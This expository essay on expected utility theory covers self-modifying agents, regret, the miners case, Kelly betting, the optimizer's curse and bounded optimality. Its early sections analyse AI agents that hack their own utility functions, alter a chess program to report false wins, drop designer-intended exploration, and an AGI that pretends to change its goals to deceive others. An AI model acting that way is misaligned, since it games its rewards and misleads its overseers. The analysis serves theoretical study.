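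Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its initial utility function, $u_1$, is the reward it receives, which depends on whether its moves are legal and who wins. The agent discovers that a bug in the interface lets it replace $u_1$, by typing a command, with a utility function that equals 1 whatever happens. Would it type the command?

The history $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to the end of step $k$, and $u_{k+1}$ is the utility function that the agent has selected by then. Everitt and colleagues define three ways for the agent to value its future.

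- A *hedonistic* agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^{k-1} u_{k+1}(h_k)$. It judges each step by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^{k-1} u_1(h_k)$, on the assumption that its present policy will choose every future action. It judges the future by its present utility function but leaves out the effect of a modification on its behaviour.
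- A *realistic* agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but it assumes that whatever policy it adopts will choose its future actions.

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step if it keeps playing properly. Once its utility is always 1, it has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it then earns only 0.1 per step. Suppose also that it can type the command and make a normal move in the same step.

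| | Utility function used | Policy assumed to act | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. A utility of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, and no sequence of utilities between 0 and 1 can add up to more. Theorem 14 uses this argument to show that always switching to the constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Switching remains optimal even if the agent correctly predicts that its chess will get worse, because its new utility function will assign 1 whether it wins or loses.

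The ignorant agent expects to go on playing exactly as before, so it values both options at 5 and is indifferent between them. More generally, Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in which modification it makes at some point. It could therefore damage its own circuitry for no reason. Everitt and colleagues conclude that hedonistic and ignorant agents can both perform arbitrarily badly by the utility function they started with.

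Neither result is a counterexample to the guarantee. If the hedonistic agent's utility function is $u_1$, then typing the command is self-undermining in expectation, and an ideal maximiser of $u_1$ wouldn't do it. If the agent instead wanted high utility readings later, it got what it wanted. Miller and colleagues take this second view of a related case, in which an AGI tampers with an internal memory unit that measures its progress. They think we should conclude that we were wrong about the AGI's goal, which was always a high number in the memory unit.

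The ignorant agent may have no idea that the command would affect its play. If so, the command is no worse than playing on, according to the agent's own credences. But Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still calculate values in the ignorant way. Its calculation would then be wrong because it would leave out something the agent knows.

The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone. It gets 0.5 from its current move but expects only 0.1 per step after that, so it values the command at 0.5 + (0.9 × 1) = 1.4. By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by $u_1$, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by $u_1$ in the situations that actually arise.

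The proof is another induction. Suppose the agent considers adopting a new policy that would act suboptimally after some observation. Keeping its original policy would be at least as good after every observation and strictly better after that one. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so keeping the original policy has higher expected utility, and the agent won't adopt the new one. Any policy it adopts must therefore act optimally at the next step, and the same argument applies to the step after that.

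Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by expected $u_1$-utility given the policies that will really be in force, which is exactly what a realistic agent maximises. Theorem 16 still goes further than an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who proved that an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Even an ignorant agent has such a policy, but it may also have disastrous optimal policies. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. It also allows harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves in the same way, and doesn't require a utility function that penalises self-modification.

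The theorem covers only histories the agent actually reaches. If the chess agent is going to open with its king's pawn, it may adopt a successor that would play terribly after opening with the queen's pawn. The result about plans had the same exception. The theorem also assumes the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, something agents with limited computing power often won't know.

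An agent that keeps its utility function still might not play chess. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. A realistic agent may also remove habits that its designers wanted it to keep. Designers often make a learning agent try apparently inferior actions now and then, in case its picture of the world is wrong. If this exploration lowers expected utility by the agent's current credences, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself to stop exploring.

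### When others reward a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations don't depend on its changes to itself. This holds for the chess program, whose replies depend on the agent's moves and not on its reasons for making them. But if other agents can see what an agent wants, they may treat it better when it wants something else. Changing its utility function can then give the agent higher expected utility, as measured by its present utility function.

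In his original argument, Omohundro allowed that an agent might add a term to its utility function that makes it want revenge, even when revenge sets back its other goals, so that others are afraid to attack it. Miller and colleagues develop the idea with a game between an AGI and a person called Alice, who can play Nice or Mean. The AGI promises to reward her if she plays Nice. But once she has done so, giving her the reward would only leave the AGI worse off, so she expects it to break the promise and plays Mean.

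Suppose that Nice is worth 10 to the AGI, Mean is worth 0, and giving Alice the reward lowers the AGI's utility by 3. If the AGI keeps its utility function, it gets 0. If it visibly changes the function so that breaking a promise would lower its utility by more than 3, Alice plays Nice and the AGI gives her the reward. That outcome is worth 7 by the original function. The AGI therefore does better by its original function if it makes the change, even though it will later give away a reward that it would have kept under that function.

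Miller and colleagues argue that changing its utility function can itself be part of the AGI's optimal behaviour. One might object that the AGI could keep its original function and just behave like an agent with the new one, since by definition no behaviour does better by the original function than the behaviour that is optimal for it. But Alice responds to what the AGI wants as well as to what it does, and she won't play Nice unless she believes that it will want to pay her. The AGI therefore can't get the 7 by promising to act as if it had changed.

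An AGI would do even better by only pretending to change, which would get it 10 if Alice believed it. If she would play Mean on seeing through the pretence, pretending would have higher expected utility than really changing whenever it had more than a 70% chance of success. Others know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect agents to change their goals only when others can at least partly observe those goals and the agents care how others will treat them. An AGI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goals.

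In another of their cases, two agents must agree on how to split \$100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly comes to hate receiving less than \$80 will probably get \$80, but if both agents do this, neither gets anything. In a third case, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and that would be a success by its original utility function.

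In each case, the agent at the time prefers changing its goal to keeping it, so the change isn't self-undermining in expectation. But the agent then judges any further changes by its new utility function, and a series of changes can end very badly by the original one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, which each expects to produce more of what it originally wanted. To make the alliance binding, each changes its utility function to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

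Suppose that fighting would leave the universe with 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave it with no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. By the allies' shared function, fighting is worth 100 and giving in is worth 150, so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser's goal is now to rid the universe of paperclips. Each change scored better by the function it was using at the time. But by its original function it has failed about as badly as it could, because it was no longer using that function when it made the second change.

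Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximiser should have protected itself at the first change. It could have given its new utility function a large penalty for any later change that was worse according to the original function. But an ally has less reason to trust an agent whose old goal still limits how it can change. If the maximiser had thought a meeting like this likely, it would have needed to weigh the value of the alliance against the risk of losing its goal entirely. Since it didn't expect the meeting, the first change may well have been right, given what it knew.

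### Wanting not to maximise

All these agents have goals that make sense independently of how they choose. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, a short 2019 essay, Schwarz considers an agent with a goal that doesn't. The agent has to choose between an apple and a banana. It likes apples, but it has a stronger and independent desire not to maximise expected utility.

Suppose that having the apple adds 1 to an option's utility, and that choosing an option that doesn't maximise expected utility adds 2. If only the apple maximises, the apple is worth 1 and the banana 2, so the banana has higher expected utility. If only the banana maximises, the apple is worth 3 and the banana 0, so the apple has higher expected utility. If both maximise, neither gets the extra 2, so the apple is worth 1 and the banana 0, and they don't both maximise. Since every case leads to a contradiction, Schwarz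 concludes that at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility.

This agent doesn't undermine itself by maximising, because it never chooses a worse option over a better one. The guarantee compares the expected utilities of options, and here we can't assign them consistently. The problem is how the outcomes are described. "I get a banana and don't maximise" is a complete outcome only if we already know which option maximises, and we can't know that until we have assigned utilities to the outcomes.

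If an agent's only desire is not to maximise expected utility, Schwarz thinks every option arguably has the same expected utility. Any choice then maximises expected utility, so the agent can never get what it wants.

The paradox arises only if the desire is about the present choice. An agent that wanted its *later* self to stop maximising could satisfy that desire without contradiction. If it were offered a pill that would make it choose at random from tomorrow onwards, it could work out in the usual way the expected utility of taking the pill. If it wanted the change enough, taking the pill would maximise expected utility, so it would take it.

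## Why can the best available choice turn out badly?

An ideal maximiser that keeps both its rule and its goal can still get a bad result, because it usually has to choose before it knows what state the world is in. For the patient, medicine 2 is the better choice ex ante but the worse one ex post if she has illness 1. These judgements don't conflict, because the first averages over both illnesses and the second is based only on the one she has.

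### Regret

The *regret* of a choice is the utility of the best option in the actual state minus the utility of the option the agent chose. It does not depend on how the agent feels about the choice.

| | Regret if illness 1 (credence 0.4) | Regret if illness 2 (credence 0.6) | Expected regret | Expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 0 | 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Medicine 2 | 9 | 0 | 3.6 | 6 | 9.6 |

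The sums match because 9.6 is what she could expect if someone told her which illness she had before she chose: (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 10). Every option's expected utility falls short of that figure by exactly its expected regret. In general, let $m(s)$ be the highest utility that any available option gives in state $s$. The regret of option $A$ in that state is $m(s) - u(A,s)$, so its expected regret is

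$$ER(A) = \sum_s P(s)\,m(s) - EU(A).$$

The first term is the same for every option, as long as the agent's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. So the option with the highest expected utility also has the lowest expected regret. A maximiser will sometimes wish it had chosen differently, but no other way of choosing would bring its utility closer, on average, to what it would have got with full knowledge.

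The patient's remaining 3.6 of expected regret comes from her ignorance. A perfect test would raise her expected utility by 3.6, and the test that is right 80% of the time would raise it by 2.04.

All this concerns averages. The largest possible regret is 9 with medicine 2 and 7 with medicine 1, so someone who wanted to keep the worst possible regret small would take medicine 1. Maximising expected utility also doesn't minimise the chance of regret, and can even make regret certain.

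### The miners

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts as flood water rises. The rescuers don't know which shaft, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, all ten live, but if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns. The example comes from Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, who adapted it from Donald Regan and made the two shafts equally likely.

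| | Miners in A (credence 0.5) | Miners in B (credence 0.5) | Expected lives saved | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

A maximiser that counts every life equally blocks neither shaft. It would block one only if it were more than 90% sure the miners were in it. Yet it knows in advance that blocking one of the shafts would save one more life, though it doesn't know which. Parfit calls blocking neither right given what the rescuers have reason to believe, but "certain to be objectively wrong".

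The miners are in either shaft A or shaft B, but the rescuers can't choose to "block whichever shaft the miners are in", because they don't know which it is. Blocking A is better than blocking neither if the miners are in A, and blocking B is better if they are in B, but no available option is better in both cases. So even if the rescuers ought to block A when the miners are in A, and B when they are in B, it doesn't follow that they ought to block one or the other.

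G. E. Moore held that we ought to do whatever is in fact best, and that we can be justified in doing what is probably best. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this can't justify blocking neither, which is certainly not best. They also doubt Moore's advice in general. A driver who speeds through a blind crossing on a country road will very probably meet no one, so speeding is probably best. It is still a terrible idea, because a collision would be much worse than a short delay. The same odds might justify speeding if the hazard were a mud puddle. Moore's advice depends only on how likely a choice is to be best, so it ignores the size of the possible loss.

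Suppose an adviser who knows the miners are in shaft A tells the rescuers to block it. Many philosophers would say the adviser and the rescuers are using "ought" in different senses, one relative to all the facts and the other to the rescuers' evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser seems to be disagreeing with the rescuers rather than talking about something else. They also describe an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow. Because of a weak clay wall, blocking A will save nine miners wherever they are, while either of the other options will save all ten or none. This adviser rightly tells the rescuers to block A, although that too is certain not to be the best choice given all the facts.

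Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution is to give up modus ponens, a standard rule of logic, for conditionals like those in the tempting argument. The guarantee holds whether or not they are right. Rescuers who trust either adviser will change their credences and block A. Until they hear the advice, blocking neither shaft has the highest expected utility by their own credences, and the adviser's knowledge doesn't make that choice self-undermining in expectation.

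### Ten rounds of double or nothing

The miners' rescuers give up the chance of a perfect result for a safe one. A maximiser with different utilities can do the opposite and choose a plan that will almost certainly leave it with nothing.

Suppose an agent can bet in each of ten rounds, staking any share of its wealth. With probability 0.6 it gets back twice its stake, and otherwise it loses the stake. Suppose also that its utility is linear in wealth. If it has wealth $x$ and stakes a share $f$, its expected wealth after the round is

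$$0.6\,x(1+f) + 0.4\,x(1-f) = x(1 + 0.2f).$$

This is highest when $f = 1$, so the agent stakes everything in the last round, which multiplies its expected wealth by 1.2. Multiplying every outcome of the ninth round by 1.2 doesn't change which stake is best there, so the agent stakes everything in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

If the maximiser stakes everything in each of ten even-money rounds, with a 60% chance of winning each, its expected final wealth is $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.19, times its starting wealth. But it has any money left only if it wins all ten rounds, which has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, and leaves it with 1,024 times its starting wealth. *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, a lecture note by the statistician Ferguson, gives an example with twenty rounds and a two-thirds chance of winning each. Staking everything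 in each round, which Ferguson calls "silly", multiplies expected wealth by about 315 but leaves a 0.03% chance of having any.

Betting everything in all ten rounds would be silly for most people, but it is consistent for an agent with linear utility. Such an agent is indifferent between keeping its wealth and taking a 1 in 1,024 chance of multiplying it by 1,024. The ten rounds give it about a 1 in 165 chance of that prize, so it prefers to bet, having already taken into account that it will almost always lose.

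The regret identity applies here too, so the agent that stakes everything in every round has the lowest expected regret, even though it almost always goes broke. With hindsight, the best plan would have been to stake everything in the winning rounds and nothing in the others, which gives about 110 times the original wealth on average. Staking everything in every round has an expected regret of about 104 times the original wealth, compared with about 109 for never betting.

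The maximiser won't want to abandon the plan midway either. After nine wins it has 512 times its original wealth, and it stakes everything on a bet with a 40% chance of leaving it with nothing, because keeping the money has a utility of 512 and betting has an expected utility of 614.4.

### Why would another maximiser stake only a fifth?

An agent with logarithmic utility treats every doubling of its wealth as an equal gain, whether it is going from \$100 to \$200 or from \$1m to \$2m. Losing everything is infinitely bad for it, since the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. In each round it chooses $f$ to maximise

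$$0.6\log(1+f) + 0.4\log(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, so $f = 0.2$. More generally, if the chance $q$ of winning an even-money bet is above one half, this agent stakes a fraction $2q - 1$ of its wealth, which is known as the *Kelly rule*.

The rule comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which describes a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet on them. He would stake everything if the wire were always right. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything on each bet still maximises his expected money, but he will go broke with probability one if he never stops. Kelly looked for the fixed share of his wealth the gambler should bet each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. This share maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth.

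Here is how different fixed shares do over ten rounds, starting with a wealth of 1.

| Share staked | Expected final wealth | Wealth after 6 wins and 4 losses | Chance of finishing ahead | Expected natural log of final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.59 | 0.71 | 38% | −0.34 |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% | −∞ |

Expected wealth rises with the share staked, all the way to 100%. The expected logarithm of wealth peaks at 20%, and staking more than about 39% makes it lower than not betting at all. An agent that stakes 50% ends up poorer than it started if it wins six rounds out of ten, the most likely number. The Kelly bettor, which stakes 20%, still has about 11% of its wealth after ten straight losses. If it wins all ten rounds, it has 6.19 times its starting wealth, which is only the average result for an agent that stakes everything.

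Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He insisted that his reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler's gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should maximise expected money on each bet.

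But Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich. So for ten rounds, the case for staking 20% depends on the agent's utility function. Ferguson proves that an agent with logarithmic utility should follow the Kelly rule over any finite number of rounds, even if the chance of winning changes between rounds and the agent doesn't yet know the later chances. The logarithm of its final wealth is a sum with one term per round, so it can choose the best stake for each round separately.

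### In defence of options that usually lose

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On expected utility, part 2* that it can be right to choose an option that will predictably lose. For example, he favours a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one life for certain, even for someone who will face the choice only once.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, don't think it is enough to defend maximising, as people usually do, by saying that it works out in the long run. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an old medicine works on a new strain of a disease. Either it works every time or it never does, so people could choose it over and over without saving anyone. And someone choosing a career may get only one try.

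The first of Carlsmith's three other arguments builds a long shot out of ordinary gambles. Many people would rather save five lives if a coin lands heads than save one for certain. Many would also rather save fifteen on heads than five for certain. Someone who takes both gambles has swapped one certain life for a 25% chance of saving fifteen. If they accept each gamble but reject the combination, they will pay in advance to give up the second flip, then pay again to get it back if the first coin lands heads. Suppose instead that someone is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a coin flip to save twice as many. Seven flips take them from one certain life to about a 0.8% chance of saving 128, and a 1% chance of saving 1,000 is both more likely to succeed and would save more people.

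This argument relies on the independence condition, which people with Allais preferences violate. Its conclusion is also limited, because it assumes the agent will accept every flip. The maximiser who assigned utility 1 to saving one person and 50 to saving a thousand can't be indifferent to all seven flips, since that would give saving 128 people a utility of 128. It will refuse at least one flip, and it can refuse the long shot without inconsistency. Carlsmith accepts that the theory doesn't determine what is worth risking. He also notes that with an unbounded utility function the same reasoning leads to fanaticism, where some prize is large enough to justify giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of it.

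His second argument does more to support valuing lives equally. In it, one ball is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Bob, one of the thousand, doesn't care whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, because they are equally likely. So we can move Bob to ball 2, Sally to ball 3, and so on until each ball saves ten people. The gamble is now certain to save ten people, which is clearly better than saving one for certain.

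The third argument is that the gamble raises everyone's chance of survival from 0.1% to 1% if the one certain rescue would go to a person chosen at random. All 1,000 people would then want the rescuer to gamble. If everyone knows who would be saved, that person will want the certain rescue. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian reply that giving all the chances to one arbitrary person can't be better than sharing them equally. I find this reply weaker than the rest, because people who think we have special duties to an identified person will reject it.

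The same reasoning can support staking everything for ten rounds. Suppose a doctor has 100 doses of a medicine to stake, each dose saves a life, and 102,400 people need one. If the doctor hands out the doses at random, each person has about a 0.1% chance of getting one. Betting all the doses in every round raises that chance to about 0.6%. Everyone who needs a dose would want the doctor to bet, even though by far the most likely result is that they all die. The argument doesn't apply to one person's savings, because a thousandth house does much less for its owner than the first, while the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first.

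Carlsmith argues that the actual outcome is what matters, so a loss is just as bad when the choice that led to it was reasonable. He concludes that someone who takes a long shot should keep trying to improve the odds and shouldn't dismiss failure because it was likely.

### Can a rule that ruins its user be right?

Many people will still feel that a rule can't be right if it almost surely ruins whoever follows it. One version of this objection relies on the general principle that an agent should prefer whatever will probably leave it better off. After ten rounds, the Kelly bettor has a 99.4% chance of being richer than the agent that stakes everything.

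This principle fails in the miners case. Suppose the rescuers become 60% confident that the miners are in shaft A. The principle then favours blocking A, because that will probably turn out better than blocking neither. But this choice is reckless, since it saves only six people on average instead of nine and has a 40% chance of killing all ten. Like Moore's advice, the principle fails because it depends only on how often an option comes out ahead, and not on by how much.

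A better version of the objection is that being broke is too bad for a 0.6% chance of a fortune to make up for it. This is true for nearly everyone, but then their utility isn't linear in wealth, and maximising expected utility won't lead them to stake everything. We can check whether their utility is linear before they bet by asking if they would swap all they own for a 1 in 1,024 chance of 1,024 times as much. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat money as utility, but not a reason to stop maximising expected utility.

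*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that the arbitrariness of utility "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour", and that we should judge gambles by how wealth grows over time instead. The complaint is partly fair, since expected utility theory gives no grounds to condemn an agent that really does value money linearly. There is also some evidence that people attend to growth. In an experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, people's choices roughly matched logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and linear utility when gambles added to or subtracted from it.

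But growth doesn't settle how much to stake, either. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average growth rate by its variability. For the same 60% bet, this measure favours not betting, whereas Kelly's favours staking 20%. The choice between the two measures depends on how much the agent cares about variability. And an agent with only ten rounds may not care about the long run.

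The hardest version of the problem replaces money with utility. *The train to crazy town* quotes Sam Atis's version of a case from Thomas Hurka, in which pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the utility in the world and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press raises expected utility by 2%, so ten presses raise it by about 22%, but they leave only a 0.12% chance that anything survives. A curved utility function doesn't avoid this problem, because the button doubles utility itself.

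The case requires the agent to have unusual preferences, though. If destruction has utility 0 and the promised world has twice the utility of the present one, the agent must be indifferent between keeping the present world for certain and taking an even chance of the promised world or destruction. Few people would accept that gamble, so for them the promised world doesn't have twice the utility. An agent that thinks no possible world has even 1.96 times the utility of this one won't press the button.

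A higher limit gives less protection. If the best possible world has five times the utility of the present one, the agent presses twice and then stops, because a third press would swap a certain utility of 4 for a 51% chance of at most 5. Pressing twice gives the world only a 26% chance of surviving and raises expected utility by 4%. This is alarming, but the agent isn't undermining its own goals in expectation. Anyone who wants to stop it has to object to those goals, or to the independence condition that lets a large enough prize outweigh a probable catastrophe. If the agent's utility has no upper limit and the button never stops working, there may be no best time to stop, and it is unclear whether the guarantee still holds.

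## What goes wrong when the agent cannot compute the expectation exactly?

The gambler who stakes everything and the patient who takes the wrong medicine both calculate their expected utilities correctly. They lose because they don't know the state of the world. A *bounded agent* has the further problem that its time, memory or accuracy of calculation is limited, so it has to take the option with the highest *estimated* expected utility. The guarantee assumes exact calculation, so it doesn't apply to a bounded agent. Every real agent is bounded, and the philosopher Vann McGee has argued that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could be an ideal maximiser.

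Even if the agent is as likely to overestimate an option as to underestimate it, the errors don't cancel out, because the agent uses the estimates to choose.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that an agent has ten options, each of which would have an expected utility of 0 if the agent could calculate it exactly from its own credences and utilities. The agent only has time for a rough calculation, which gives the exact value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the agent takes the option with the highest estimate, which probably has a large positive error. The highest of ten such estimates averages about 1.54, so the agent expects about 1.54 on average but gets an average of 0.

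*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.56 with two to 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four. With thirty it is about 2, according to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. So an agent that considers more options without evaluating each one more carefully will overrate its choice by more.

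The effect doesn't require the options to be equally good. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $c$ be the option the agent chooses and $b$ the one that is really best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $c$, and the second because $c$ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimate for $b$ is unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is $b$. The left-hand side, which is the agent's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more.

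The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. If the true values are −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best one 98% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). A faulty simulation had led them to publish much smaller disappointment figures for options that differ in value, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54.

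Shared errors also do less damage. Smith and Winkler give the example of plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on one estimate of how much oil there is. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. Suppose two options are equally good, and the agent is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by 1. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. Because the agent picks the option with the higher estimate, it overrates its choice by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, it overrates its choice half the time and underrates it the other half, so on average it is not disappointed.

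*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) suggests everyday cases, such as checkout lanes that turn out slower than expected and second dates that are less exciting than the first.

With ten worthless options, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, since it would have got 0 whatever it chose. Suppose it also has an eleventh option that it knows is worth exactly 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten rough estimates is above 1, in which case the agent chooses a worthless option instead. It gets 0.18 on average, when it could have had 1 every time. This agent is self-undermining in expectation, because the option it rejected has the higher expected utility when calculated exactly from its own credences and utilities.

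### Correcting the estimates

An ideal maximiser doesn't suffer from the optimiser's curse, because it can't expect that, on average, it will later value its choice less. An agent that can predict its own disappointment has failed to account for what it knows about the errors in its estimates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as evidence about the true values. Before the analysis, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible true values (its *prior*) and to the possible errors. Afterwards, it uses Bayes' rule to work out the average true value of each option given the estimates, and chooses the option for which this is highest. Suppose that the true values are independent and normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that the errors have variance $\sigma^2$. The corrected value of option $i$ is then

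$$\frac{\tau^2 V_i + \sigma^2 m}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

This moves every estimate towards $m$, which is why statisticians call it *shrinkage*. Noisier estimates move further. In the example with ten worthless options, an agent that knew all the true values were 0 would have $\tau^2 = 0$ and would shrink every estimate to 0.

A more realistic agent might know only that true values average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If its errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of its ten estimates will average 2.18, but the option with that estimate will be worth only 1.09 on average. The formula halves every estimate, so the agent expects 1.09 on average, which is what it gets. With exact calculations, it would have found the best of the ten, which is worth 1.54 on average. Shrinkage therefore removes the disappointment but not the 0.45 loss from imprecision.

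Halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged, but if some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option the agent chooses. In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader describes ten boxes of gold coins. The first is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but somebody made each of their labels by rolling two twenty-sided dice, subtracting one from the other and adding the difference to 45. The nine labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. An agent that trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

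The agent could have suspected this without opening a box. The dice alone would give the labels a variance of 66.5, and the variance of the nine labels is about 71.5. Real differences between the boxes therefore account for only about 5 of that variance, so the agent should shrink the nine labels most of the way to their average of 48.6. Its estimate for the box marked 60 falls to about 49.4, and it takes the first box instead. The margin is small, and with only nine labels the estimate of the real differences is rough.

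When the agent estimates its prior from the whole set of options, it is doing a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical analysis and that a separate article did so a year later.

The remedy requires the agent to have a prior for the true values and a fair idea of how large its errors are. Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get these. One alternative he considers is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most and still reach it. If the agent needs at least 45 coins, this rule favours the first box, which can't fall short. If it needs 55, the first box is sure to fall short, and the rule favours the box marked 60. The rule doesn't need a prior, but the choice depends on the minimum, and an agent that wants as many coins as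 possible has no reason to pick one minimum over another.

Another comment on the essay contains the objection that the corrected values are only new estimates, so the agent faces the same problem again. This is partly right. If the agent has the right prior and the right model of its errors, and applies Bayes' rule correctly, the corrected values are right on average given the estimates it has, and choosing the highest adds no bias. But a bounded agent can get the prior or the error model wrong, or make a mistake in applying Bayes' rule when it shrinks its estimates, and then the curse can return.

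### When is it worth thinking longer?

More calculation would make the agent's estimates more accurate, but the harm from the delay can outweigh the benefit of the extra accuracy. Suppose a patient gets worse while her doctor works out which medicine to give her. The doctor can follow a rule of thumb, look the case up in standard tables or do a full calculation.

| Method | Hours needed | Expected utility if delay costs nothing | If each hour costs 0.2 | If each hour costs 1 |
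|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tables | 1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Full calculation | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 2 |

The full calculation is best only if delay does almost no harm. Good's theorem that a maximiser never expects to do better by avoiding free information doesn't apply here, because thinking causes delay.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses the term *calculative rationality* for eventually reaching the answer that would have been right when the agent started thinking. A chess program with this property will find the best move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament.

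In 1971 Good proposed fixing this by maximising expected utility after taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. But the doctor can't tell whether the full calculation is worth four hours without estimating how likely it is to change her choice and how much the change would be worth. Making that estimate also takes time, so she should first ask whether it is worth making, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem.

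Their answer is to evaluate whole programs instead of single decisions. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ across the environments $\mathbf{E}$ it may face, then a *bounded-optimal* agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

A designer or a learning process can solve this problem beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to solve it while deciding what to do. The best program may contain a crude rule for when to stop thinking, and that rule may be wrong in many cases, as long as no other program the machine can run does better overall.

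In the doctor's situation, where each unit of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program in their simple class runs the single method with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from delay. In another of their examples, the deadline is unpredictable and an agent has three rules. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has. The 7-second rule has only a 30% chance of finishing, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the less accurate 5-second rule alone is worth more, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it has a 50% chance of finishing.

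Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that must read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 possible neural networks, and the more accurate ones took longer to run. The best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the most productive speed, with no extra computing power.

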